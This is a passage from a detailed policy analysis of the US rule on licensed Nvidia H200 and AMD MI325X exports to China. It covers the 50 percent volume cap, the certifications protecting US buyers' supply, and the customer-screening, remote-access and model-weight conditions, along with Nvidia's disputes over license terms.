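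BIS's licensing decisions hint at the figure it uses. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) puts the total at 879,868 and reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million. An MI325X has about a third more computing power than an H200, so CNAS's estimate comes to about 881,000 actual chips, almost exactly the number approved.

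The match is closer than CNAS's rounded inputs can justify, so part of it must be coincidence. But if the approvals were all for H200s and MI325Xs, the total suggests that BIS added up its licenses and stopped near the cap. If IFP's central estimate of 817,000 is right, BIS had already exceeded the cap by about 63,000 chips. Any approvals since May would add to the total.

### Chinese orders and Chinese production

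Chinese companies wanted far more chips than the cap allows. Reuters' *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* (2026) reports orders for more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, or over $54 billion. An allowance of 850,000 would cover about 43 percent of two million. For exporters to fill those orders, US customers would have had to buy four million H200s, the same number of Hoppers of both models that Huang said Nvidia had sold outside China.

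Nvidia could have used the whole allowance without waiting years for production. It reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and IFP reports that it had made another 250,000 by early March. The cap was therefore a tighter limit than supply, but Chinese restrictions kept deliveries far below it. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported in November that the company would stop selling the chip in China altogether, which would leave most of the allowance unused.

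The allowance's size relative to China's own production depends heavily on which estimate one uses. The table compares CNAS's figure of 890,000 H200-equivalents with three estimates of Chinese output in 2026.

| Source of the estimate | Chinese output in 2026, in H200-equivalents | Allowance divided by output |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, March 2026 | about 250,000 | 3.6 |
| CNAS, January 2026 | 390,000 | 2.3 |
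| Epoch AI, later in 2026 (Huawei only) | 880,000 | 1.0 |

IFP's figure follows from its statement that one million exported chips would be about four times what China could make in a year. CNAS averaged forecasts from the research firm SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg. SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to get around part of that shortage and make 1.5 million chips. Half would be a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which apparently uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Another 430,000 would be 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI puts the total at 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is the same number of H200-equivalents because the two chips have the same TPP. This newer estimate is more detailed and agrees with a press report of Huawei's plans, so the claim that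 the allowance is twice Chinese output now looks out of date. The chips BIS had approved by May have roughly as much computing power as a year of Huawei's production.

But an H200 is worth more to a Chinese AI company than Huawei chips with the same total TPP. Huawei's 950PR moves data to and from its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, a third of the H200's rate, which makes it much slower at producing long answers from a large model. Nvidia's more mature software also lets customers use more of each chip's theoretical speed.

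Some of the most striking claims about the cap also rely on the low estimates of Chinese output. CFR calculates that a million H200s would raise the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 percent compared with relying on domestic chips. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a similar figure for 890,000 H200s. Under Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, 890,000 H200s would add about 100 percent to the year's domestic supply.

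The increase is smaller still relative to the computing power China already has. *How Much Compute Does China Have*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports two estimates of about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The lower estimate includes smuggled chips and access to Western cloud services. The full allowance would add about a third to either figure. Smugglers have already brought in an amount comparable to the allowance. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. BIS has no evident way to count smuggled chips toward the cap.

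### The effect on the American lead

The argument that the cap protects the US lead is that China's allowance is nearly fixed, while American companies keep buying newer and faster chips. CNAS, which opposes the sales, accepts that the US lead would widen if American computing power kept tripling every year and exports to China stayed fixed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so the allowance is about 4 percent of one year's production.

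The exports could cut the US lead over China in new computing power roughly in half. If three quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to the United States, American buyers will receive about 17 million H100-equivalents, some 20 times Huawei's production. If China also received 890,000 H200s that year, the ratio would fall to about 10 to 1. This rough calculation leaves out smuggling and other chip designers in both countries, such as Google. IFP separately estimates a 21- to 49-fold US advantage in computing power produced in 2026 without exports or smuggling, depending on the number format used to measure Nvidia's newest chips.

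Critics of the cap focus less on the national ratio than on what a single Chinese company could do. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s, less than a third of the allowance, would give the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, the main data center of the American company xAI, had in March 2026. The rule caps only the national total, so one buyer could take all of it, although BIS has reportedly limited individual customers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts that limit at 100,000 chips each. CNAS compares the whole allowance to nearly all the computing power OpenAI had in late 2025. That comparison may overstate the allowance, since IFP puts OpenAI's capacity at about two million H200-equivalents by the end of that year.

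CFR is more worried about the precedent. If BIS applied the same formula to the GB300, a much faster Nvidia product from the Blackwell generation, it could allow 2.5 million units into China in 2027. CFR estimates that this would raise the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000 percent. US customers buy each new generation in larger numbers than the last, so a cap of half their purchases would grow with every generation BIS added.

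The cap is a strong safeguard against China overtaking the United States in total computing power, which was unlikely anyway. It does much less to keep a Chinese laboratory from training a model close to the best American ones. That depends on how many chips one company can gather, so the terms of individual licenses matter more than the cap.

### Checking the figures

Only Nvidia is likely to have a nearly complete count of H200s in the United States, and even its records may have gaps. Many customers buy Nvidia's chips inside servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro. A chip that Nvidia sends to a server maker in Taiwan may end up in Ohio or Norway, and only chips in the United States count toward the US total. To prove US use, Nvidia would need its partners' delivery records. A distributor applying for its own license has a harder task because it needs figures for the whole US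 market, which it can probably get only from Nvidia. This could give Nvidia a say in who else can export its chips.

BIS keeps no register of domestic sales, because they need no license. Customs records should help with chips imported since January 2026, when importers had to start identifying the H200 and MI325X for the tariff, but most American H200s arrived earlier. BIS could instead ask the biggest US buyers how many they received, which would be a manageable audit because there are few of them. The exporter has a reason to assign doubtful cases to the United States, since every 100,000 chips it assigns there wrongly add 50,000 to the number it may ship to China. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that the caps might be difficult to enforce.

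Paragraph (dd) leaves several questions about the count open:

- **Separate licenses.** The exporter sending 5,000 H200s to Shanghai may not know how many other companies have sent. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's summary, applies the limit to "the AI commodities to be exported", which could mean only those 5,000. On that reading, ten exporters could each use the full allowance. The word "aggregate" in the rule, and the preamble's reference to aggregate shipments to China and Macau, make a running total much more plausible. Only BIS has the records of every license needed to keep one.
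- **Approved but unshipped chips.** The cap limits chips "exported", and companies had exported very few by late 2026. If BIS compared each application only with past exports, it could approve several times the allowance before the total reached the limit. It would have to count outstanding licenses too.
- **Resale.** Suppose an American cloud company buys 10,000 H200s, runs them for a year and sells them to a data center in Malaysia. They still count as US shipments, because the company bought them for use in the United States, and they still add 5,000 chips to the Chinese allowance. If the company had planned the resale from the start, they should not count, but Nvidia would have no easy way of knowing.
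- **Shipments through other countries.** If BIS approved some reexports to China from third countries despite the presumption of denial, it is unclear whether they would use up part of the allowance.
- **Remote use.** An H200 in Virginia might spend all its time working for a customer in Beijing. BIS does not explain whether "end-use in the United States" depends on where the chip is or where its user is. The chip's location would be the easier test to apply.

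### Exports above the cap

BIS can approve exports above the cap, because an application that fails a condition only returns to the presumption of denial. CNAS therefore describes the rule as "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint". BIS could also raise the percentage or drop the cap in a new regulation, again without asking for public comment. BIS would have applicants for the extra volume, since by May companies had sought almost four times as many chips as it had approved.

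Congress could make the cap harder to raise. On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on exports of advanced chips to countries such as China. According to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the bill would write important national security requirements from the H200 rule into law. If the final version included the cap, BIS could not raise it without Congress.

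## The certification that US buyers will not go short

The 50 percent cap takes no account of whether American customers are still waiting for chips. A separate certification does, and in it the exporter makes two promises to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS):

- **No delay.** The exporter will not fill a licensed Chinese order if that would delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, for use there, for any of the exporter's advanced-node integrated circuits. The promise allows for normal lead times.
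- **No diversion.** Chip factories will not make the Chinese order with capacity that would otherwise have produced similar or more advanced chips for US users.

BIS doesn't specify which data the exporter must supply in support.

### The promise not to delay US orders

The binding text of this condition goes well beyond the H200, although Reuters summarized it in January as a promise that there are enough H200s in the United States. It applies to advanced-node integrated circuits, which the EAR defines to include processors made at the 16/14-nanometer generation or below. This covers Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and its current gaming cards. A Texas cloud company waiting for B200s could therefore hold up H200 exports to Shanghai, even if it has no use for H200s.

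The promise also continues after BIS grants the license, because it covers new orders. Suppose BIS licenses the 5,000 H200s for the Shanghai cloud company in March. If a US customer orders B200s in May and Nvidia can deliver them on time only by postponing the H200s, Nvidia should hold back any of the 5,000 it has not yet shipped.

The allowance for normal lead times weakens the promise considerably. BIS does not define "normal", so if American buyers have waited 40 weeks for a B200 for the past year, an exporter could argue that a 40-week wait is not a delay. The seller also decides which orders to accept and what delivery dates to quote. A customer who hears in June that Nvidia has nothing available until spring may never place an order, so the wait would not count as a delayed order.

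A distributor can certify this more easily than Nvidia can, because the certification covers only the exporter's own products. A distributor that sells only H200s does not have to certify anything about deliveries of Blackwell chips.

### The promise not to divert factory capacity

Nvidia and AMD buy manufacturing capacity from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. The no-diversion promise covers "global foundry capacity" in general, so it seems to protect US users of any company's chips. If TSMC made H200s for China on wafers it would otherwise have sold to Apple for American phones, that would count as a diversion. But Nvidia can't see Apple's orders, and paragraph (dd) places no requirements on TSMC.

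An H200 needs three scarce inputs. TSMC makes the processor on a silicon wafer with its four-nanometer process, then mounts it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base, a step known as advanced packaging. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. CNAS points out that Blackwell chips depend on the same four-nanometer manufacturing and packaging as the H200. They also use the same generation of memory, HBM3E. The semiconductor research firm TechInsights examined these three inputs in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (December 2025) and concluded that extra Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers" while supply is tight.

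CNAS collected the evidence of shortage as it stood when BIS published the rule:

| Input | Supplier | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced-node wafers | TSMC | Capacity "about three times short" of demand, according to its chief executive |
| HBM | SK Hynix, with about 60 percent of the market | Sold out through 2026 |
| HBM | Micron | Committed through 2026, and able to meet only 50 to 66 percent of core customers' demand |

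These figures are nearly a year old, and the memory makers' commitments cover only 2026. They are good evidence for judging the licenses BIS granted early in the year, but not for judging a shipment in 2027. An exporter applying in December 2026 would have to show how much of next year's capacity its suppliers have already sold.

The no-diversion promise may not cover memory, because it mentions only foundry capacity, and SK Hynix and Micron are memory manufacturers. Packaging is less clear, since TSMC, a foundry, does much of it. On a literal reading, Nvidia could put scarce memory into H200s for China instead of B200s for US buyers and break only the promise about delay.

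### What 5,000 H200s could have been

Each H200 contains one very large processor die (the piece of silicon cut from the wafer) and six stacks of HBM3E. If Nvidia has the 5,000 H200s for Shanghai made new, it needs 5,000 good dies and 30,000 stacks. A B200 joins two dies, each about as large as the H200's, and has eight stacks. The number of B200s Nvidia gives up depends on which input is scarce.

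| Scarce input | B200s Nvidia could have made | Their total TPP compared with 5,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2,500 | 14 percent more |
| HBM3E stacks | 3,750 | 71 percent more |

The second row assumes that Nvidia could get the extra dies. Both rows simplify the manufacturing, because Blackwell uses a refined version of the four-nanometer process and a different type of packaging. TSMC can't switch a half-finished H200 wafer to B200s, so Nvidia has to choose between the two months before delivery.

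To establish that Nvidia had diverted production capacity from US buyers, BIS would need TSMC's wafer starts for each Nvidia product, the packaging capacity and memory assigned to each, and Nvidia's US order book with promised and actual delivery dates. If Nvidia's total wafer supply stayed flat while the H200's share rose, Nvidia must have made fewer of its other chips. BIS would still have to establish that American users would have received those chips, because Nvidia could reply that it had cut production for a customer in another country, such as France.

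The certification is harder to check if Nvidia buys extra wafers for the Chinese order. Nvidia's records would then show no loss to its other products, but TSMC, the foundry, has three times more demand than capacity and could have sold those wafers to another customer. Only TSMC knows who that might have been, and even TSMC could only estimate what it would have done without the Chinese order.

### Chips in stock and new production

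The no-diversion promise hardly restricts chips that already exist, because TSMC used the capacity to make them before anyone applied for a license. This matters a lot for the H200 because Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock, enough to last more than seven years at the rate it was selling H100s and H200s outside China in late 2025.

American buyers were therefore unlikely to miss most of those chips, though some demand remained. According to Reuters, Jensen Huang said in January that interest from China and the rest of the world was pushing up the price of renting H200s in cloud data centers. A US cloud company that ordered H200s because of the higher rental prices would have had a claim on the stock under the no-delay promise.

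New production is harder to defend. The further 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made by early March 2026 may not all have been for China, but by the arithmetic above their dies could have gone into 125,000 B200s. Measured by computing power, 250,000 H200s are only about four days of the output that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. Few customers would notice a delay that short, but the exporter has promised that there will not be "any delay".

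Nvidia could also keep the no-diversion promise by sending old stock to Shanghai and filling its Japanese orders with new H200s. The promise covers only capacity used "to produce commodities authorized by this license", and TSMC would have made the new chips for Japan. But the effect on American supply would be the same as if the new chips had gone to China.

### Whether an exporter can honestly certify

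CNAS argues that the certification "seems impossible to credibly meet". If suppliers have sold all their wafers and memory, another buyer, often an American one, is waiting for every unit that goes into a Chinese order. CNAS therefore wants BIS to place a significant burden of proof on exporters.

Nvidia says it can manage its supply chain well enough to serve both markets. After Trump's announcement in December 2025, it told Reuters that licensed H200 sales would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States". Wccftech's *NVIDIA H200 AI GPUs Witness Massive Demand In China* relays the statement and a report that the company was leaning toward adding capacity. Nvidia had given a similar assurance about the weaker H20 in 2025. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Debunks Reports of H100/H200 AI GPUs Being Sold Out* reports that the company denied that H20 sales were reducing the supply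 of other chips and said it could fill every H100 and H200 order without delay.

Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, also expected "minimal disruption" for most business customers outside China. He reasoned that Chinese companies would favor domestic chips and that the H200 was less attractive than Blackwell, according to Network World's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China*.

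Nvidia's argument is more convincing for existing stock, because CNAS's case depends on inputs that are scarce today and a finished H200 needs none of them. CNAS is more convincing on new production. Extra capacity protects American buyers from shortages only if TSMC would not otherwise have offered it to them, and Nvidia's public assurance does not address that. An exporter could probably certify honestly that a small order would cause no delay beyond normal lead times, but it is difficult to see how one could certify that no capacity anywhere would be diverted from American users.

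The memory problem would be worse for AMD than for Nvidia. Each MI325X has 256 gigabytes of HBM3E, compared with 141 for the H200, so a Chinese order for the same number of chips would use about 1.8 times as much.

### H200 production during 2026

Nvidia changed its plans several times in 2026, mostly in response to the Chinese government. In January, Huang said the company was increasing H200 production. On March 5, Reuters' *Nvidia Shifts to Next-Gen Vera Rubin Production After H200 Sales Blocked* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

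Twelve days later, Huang said instead that Nvidia had licenses for "many customers in China" and was "restarting our manufacturing", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). He also told reporters that the company had purchase orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*.

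The Financial Times report, if correct, is the best public evidence that H200s for China compete with Nvidia's newest products for manufacturing capacity. If Nvidia moved capacity from these H200s to Vera Rubin in early March, it would have had to take capacity from another product or buy more when it restarted H200 production. Rubin processors use a three-nanometer process and H200s do not, so the two products probably compete more for packaging than for wafers. When Huang discussed the restart, he did not explain where the capacity came from.

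In May, Huang said that Nvidia wanted the United States to have "the first, the most and the best" chips (quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*). By then BIS had licensed hundreds of thousands of chips, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in.

About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses in early November, waiting for the Chinese government to approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. The late-2025 stock was large enough to account for all of them. If they all came from that stock, Nvidia diverted no capacity under its licenses. If Nvidia made some of them after the March restart, it used scarce packaging and memory on chips that nobody is running.

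Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, confirmed the end of Chinese shipments on November 17. Kress gave no reason and said there were no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Chinese shipments cannot delay American orders while they are stopped, but the promises would apply again if Nvidia resumed shipping under its existing licenses.

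Neither of these November reports mentions an American customer whose order arrived late because of the Chinese sales, but this is weak evidence that nobody waited longer. A customer whose B200s come a week late cannot tell whether H200s for China were the cause, and paragraph (dd) does not give US buyers notice of Chinese orders or a procedure for objecting to them. Large buyers also depend on Nvidia for their next allocation, so they have a reason not to complain in public.

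### Buyers outside the United States

Both promises cover only chips for use in the United States. Nvidia could make a German or Japanese customer wait in order to supply a Chinese one and still comply. Orders from American companies for data centers abroad are also unprotected, such as a US cloud company's order of B200s for a site in Ireland.

CNAS sees a conflict between the certification and two of the administration's programs. The American AI Exports program promotes sales of complete American AI systems to allies, and the Pax Silica initiative is meant to secure AI supply chains among trusted partners. Because the certification protects only US buyers, exporters have a reason to let allied customers absorb any shortage.

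### The GAIN AI Act

Congress has considered giving American buyers priority by law. The GAIN AI Act, a bill from Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern, and to certify that they had no backlog of US orders.

A backlog is much easier to check than a delay or a diversion, because officials would only have to ask whether American customers were waiting. Under the January rule, they have to work out whether the Chinese order caused the wait. A statute would also bind BIS, which the January rule does not do.

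The likely drawback is that popular chips would almost never qualify for export, since Nvidia's newest products usually have a waiting list. The H200 might have had a better chance. American companies were buying so few that they would probably have declined most of the 700,000 in stock if offered them.

The bill failed in 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove it from that year's defense bill. Banks told Huang at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

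It is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders now plan to attach to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act (on tracking exported chips) and the MATCH Act (on chipmaking equipment). Nvidia and AMD had lobbied the administration to remove or soften the defense bill's chip provisions, Mills (2026) reported in September in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, nevertheless endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

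The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Faisal does not describe a right of first refusal for American buyers in the package. The supply certification could still become law if the final text keeps the House committee's plan to codify requirements from the H200 rule. Congress had not passed the defense bill as of December 4.

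## Customer screening, remote access and physical security

The cap and the supply certification limit how many chips may be exported to China. Paragraphs (dd)(1)(v) to (viii) cover who uses the chips after they arrive.

A company can use an H200 without owning one. A cloud provider in Shanghai can give a customer in Chengdu a login, and the customer can then upload its data and code, run them on the chips and download the result, such as a trained AI model. A weapons laboratory would get most of the benefit of owning the chips this way, without receiving any hardware.

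According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. In the January 2026 rule, BIS regulated cloud rentals only indirectly, by making the export of the chips depend on promises about renting them out later. This gives BIS some influence over Chinese cloud companies, but much less once the chips have shipped.

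### What the exporter must collect

Items (v) to (vii) are all meant to keep organizations on the Entity List, certain sanctioned parties, and military or military-intelligence end users away from the chips. Item (viii) covers the physical security of the building. The exporter submits the information for all four items to BIS, but the Chinese buyer has most of it.

| Item | Who has the information | What the binding text requires | Promise about future conduct? |
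|---|---|---|---|
| (v) KYC procedures | The Chinese buyer | A description of procedures to prevent remote access by barred parties | No |
| (vi) Remote end users | The Chinese buyer, or another party to the deal that knows the users | A list of intended users with ties to eight countries | No |
| (vii) Cloud services | The Chinese buyer and its cloud customers | The exporter "verifies" three points | Yes, on model weights and trained algorithms |
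| (viii) Physical security | The Chinese buyer | A description | No |

The information may pass through more companies than the table shows. Quartz (2026) reports that Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, confirmed that it may sell H200s in China under Nvidia's license. A renter's name could then go from the cloud company to Lenovo and Nvidia before it reaches BIS.

Under Part 764 of the EAR, an exporter's certifications to BIS on all four items stay in effect after it makes them, and it must notify BIS in writing if it learns that a material fact has changed. If Nvidia learned that a Shanghai cloud company had dismissed its screening staff after the certification, Nvidia would have to report it. But paragraph (dd) doesn't require the exporter to check for changes, so an exporter that doesn't ask will have little to report. BIS could fix this by requiring regular updates as a license term.

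**Know-your-customer procedures.** In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects the buyer to use "rigorous" procedures. The binding text omits that word and only requires the exporter to obtain a description of the procedures. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) follows the preamble in its client summary, which is the safer reading for an exporter seeking approval. Still, accurately describing poor procedures would satisfy the wording of item (v), and officials would then have to refuse the license on the merits. BIS doesn't list what screening must include. Serious screening would establish who owns the customer, who is paying and what the customer plans to compute, and would repeat the check when ownership changes.

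**Remote end users.** The exporter must list the intended users who are in one of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there. A Chinese cloud company therefore has to name nearly everyone it plans to rent the chips to, which is easy if it has three large customers but close to impossible if it rents by the hour. The Shanghai company's 5,000 H200s would fill 625 eight-chip servers. If each server went to a new customer every two weeks, there would be about 16,000 rentals a year. The exporter would not know most of those customers when it applied, and item (vi) covers only "intended" users.

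Listing a user lets officials check the name but does not bar the user, and officials may still approve the license. The list leaves out several countries under a US arms embargo, such as Myanmar, although the ban on access by barred parties applies to users anywhere.

Russia and Iran are on the list partly because both already obtain restricted technology through China. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, reports that Russian technology companies had gained access to H200s by late 2025, including for a cloud service, despite US controls. Renting from a Chinese provider would therefore be only one of several ways for a Russian company to use the chips.

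**Physical security.** A description of locks, guards and cameras is useful against thieves, but it is little help with Washington's main worry, that the buyer itself will move the chips, because the guards work for the buyer. Item (viii) doesn't require an inventory of serial numbers. It also leaves out cybersecurity, so the exporter need not explain how the data center would keep out a hacker who stole a customer's password. Many cloud companies rent space in buildings that other companies run, and a buyer that does so may not control who enters.

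### Model weights and trained algorithms

Item (vii) applies only if the buyer or end user offers Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the renting out of computing power over a network. The exporter must verify that the provider or its IaaS customers comply with the ban on barred parties, and that they will not do two things:

- transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS";
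- give a barred party remote access, directly or indirectly, to "any algorithm trained on" the chips.

These promises go further than a ban on renting because a trained model is valuable even without the chips used to train it. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits each, take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A barred company that obtained them could run the model on Huawei chips.

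The drafting is loose enough that the promise on weights, read literally, could require BIS's authorization even for a transfer to a user named in the license. BIS more likely meant that either disclosure or authorization would be enough. The exporter may also verify all this "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", so the verification could consist of a signed letter from the Chinese buyer.

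The promise on weights also conflicts with the common practice in China of publishing them. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. If it trained one of them on licensed H200s, publication would give the weights to a very large number of undisclosed users. DeepSeek also publishes its models, but it is mainly a model developer. If it doesn't rent out computing power, item (vii) does not apply to it, so it could publish a model trained on its own H200s without breaking any promise in that item, even though the risk from a published model is the same.

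Public chatbots raise a similar problem because item (vii) has no exception for services open to the public. An army officer who uses a chatbot trained on the chips has remote access to a trained algorithm, so a cloud company would have to screen every user of its consumer apps to keep the promise in full.

Few other US export rules restrict model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule created a control category for the weights of some advanced models, but BIS removed that category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. A provider that breaks its promise about weights may therefore violate the terms of a chip license without violating any separate control on the weights.

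### A rental that the rule should stop

A software company in Hefei wants to rent 512 of the Shanghai company's H200s for six weeks to train a model. A manufacturer on the Entity List owns 60 percent of it. The conditions offer five chances to stop the deal or limit the damage:

1. When the exporter applies for its license, the Hefei company should appear on the list of remote end users, because it is in China. Officials can look up its owner and refuse the license, or grant it on the condition that the Hefei company gets no access. If the company becomes a customer later, the list does not help.
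2. When the Hefei company signs up, the cloud company's KYC procedures should reveal the main shareholder, which China's public company register would normally show. A shell company with stand-in shareholders would be much harder to catch.
3. Before the rental starts, the cloud company should refuse access if the customer is a barred party or is acting for one.
4. After training, the cloud company should not let an undisclosed customer download the weights.
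5. If the manufacturer then asks to use the model over the network, the cloud company should refuse, because the manufacturer is on the Entity List.

Only the first check gives an American official the customer's name. The Shanghai company carries out the other four, and it would lose business each time it rejected a customer.

The third check also has a legal complication. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. The United States then agreed to postpone that extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China (Alper and Lawder, 2026, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*). During the postponement, when BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips, a listed organization's subsidiary was not automatically barred unless it was on the list itself. The cloud company could have accepted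 the Hefei company as a customer if the manufacturer got no access through it, although the Hefei company's ownership would have been an obvious warning sign. The year ended in November 2026, so the Hefei company is now barred in its own right unless the government has extended the postponement.

Shell companies are a proven way to evade customer screening. CNAS cites the case of Sophgo, a chip designer that Huawei probably used as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. TSMC had strong commercial reasons to obey US rules but still missed the connection.

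### The dispute over Nvidia's license terms

A dispute over these conditions became public when the rule was less than three weeks old. On February 3, 2026, Reuters (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that a national security review was holding up H200 sales. Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether they would get licenses and on what terms.

The next day Reuters reported that the government was willing to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy H200s (*Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*, carried by The Standard). According to a person familiar with the matter, the government had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve the license. But Nvidia had not accepted some of the conditions, including the draft KYC requirement, which was meant to keep the chips from China's military. It was also negotiating the terms for other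 Chinese customers.

Such bargaining is normal. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the department typically sends the other agencies a pending license with proposed conditions. Once they agree, the applicant may see the conditions and suggest changes, which go back to the agencies for approval. Nvidia's hesitation was therefore part of the licensing process rather than a refusal.

Nvidia replied that it was only an intermediary between the government and the customers who would have to comply. "We aren't able to accept or reject license conditions on our own," a spokesperson said. It said that KYC was important but "not the issue", and that the market would keep moving to foreign alternatives unless the terms were "commercially practical".

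Nvidia's argument is partly convincing. It can't screen ByteDance's customers, and it would be foolish to promise screening that ByteDance had not agreed to do. But Nvidia is more than an intermediary, because paragraph (dd) makes the exporter responsible for the certifications. Its statement that KYC was not the issue is also hard to reconcile with the Reuters account, unless Nvidia accepted screening in principle and objected to the terms of this draft. It could plausibly have objected to a requirement to list every renter in advance, given how cloud companies sell their services, but it did not say which terms it found impractical.

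At a congressional hearing on February 10, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the license terms "very detailed" and said that Commerce had worked them out with the State Department and that Nvidia "must live with" them. Asked whether China could be trusted to respect the limits on the chips' use, he deferred to President Trump, according to Alper and Lawder.

The State, Defense and Energy departments routinely review license applications. Lutnick named only State, which suggests that it had an unusually large part in writing the terms. He did not say which terms came from State, and the government has not published them.

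The dispute ended with licenses. Nvidia received one for small amounts of H200s in February, and by May 14 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips. Neither side has said whether the KYC terms changed in between. Given Lutnick's remark, Nvidia probably accepted most of them, but the agencies could have softened the draft without announcing it.

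Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports another possible license term, that buyers must use the chips only within China. It also reports that Chinese regulators had told companies to use them only abroad. If both are true, no buyer could satisfy both governments. Blockport is a weak source, since it dates the licenses to December 2025, before the rule existed. The US term is still plausible, because the January policy covers only end users in China and Macau.

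### Whether Chinese companies would screen their customers

CNAS objects to the know-your-customer conditions mainly because they rely on companies like Alibaba to screen and report customers even when this conflicts with the Communist Party's directives. It calls that expectation "unrealistic", especially since Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services.

Chinese law makes the problem worse than CNAS's short account suggests. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 bars anyone from carrying out another country's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organizations, and it lets the targets sue. A cloud company that kept its promise to Nvidia and turned away the Hefei company because of the Entity List might therefore break Chinese law. The Data Security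 Law, also from 2021, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official permission. Chinese authorities could apply this ban to a customer list meant for BIS.

Chinese companies sometimes follow American rules against their government's wishes. In early 2024, several large Chinese banks restricted payments from Russia after the United States threatened sanctions on foreign banks that financed Russia's war effort. Beijing opposed those sanctions, but the banks needed access to the dollar, and American officials had a good chance of discovering forbidden payments.

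A cloud company with H200s has weaker reasons to comply. BIS could refuse to license more chips or add the company to the Entity List, which would hurt a large business with foreign suppliers. But American officials can't see who logs in to a server in Shanghai, and the prospect of more H200s matters little while Beijing discourages companies from buying them. A company might well reject a small Russian customer to protect its supply, but it is much less likely to reject a Chinese military institute that has the government's support.

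The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reaches a similar judgment in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). It grants that the safeguards could in theory screen out forbidden users, but considers it "structurally very difficult" to verify intended use inside China.

Supporters of the sales can answer that imperfect screening is better than none. BIS gets no customer list for smuggled chips and learns nothing from Huawei's sales. BIS claims in the preamble that the conditions give "additional transparency on the commodities being exported", and Nvidia makes a similar comparison when it warns about foreign alternatives.

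BIS knows far more about chips sold under license than about smuggled ones. Nvidia's records show how many chips it sold, when they shipped and who bought them, and BIS can punish Nvidia for falsifying those records. But the argument that licensed sales improve transparency is weak for facts that only the Chinese buyer has, such as who rents the chips and where the trained models go. BIS's own claim is about transparency of "commodities" and does not mention users.

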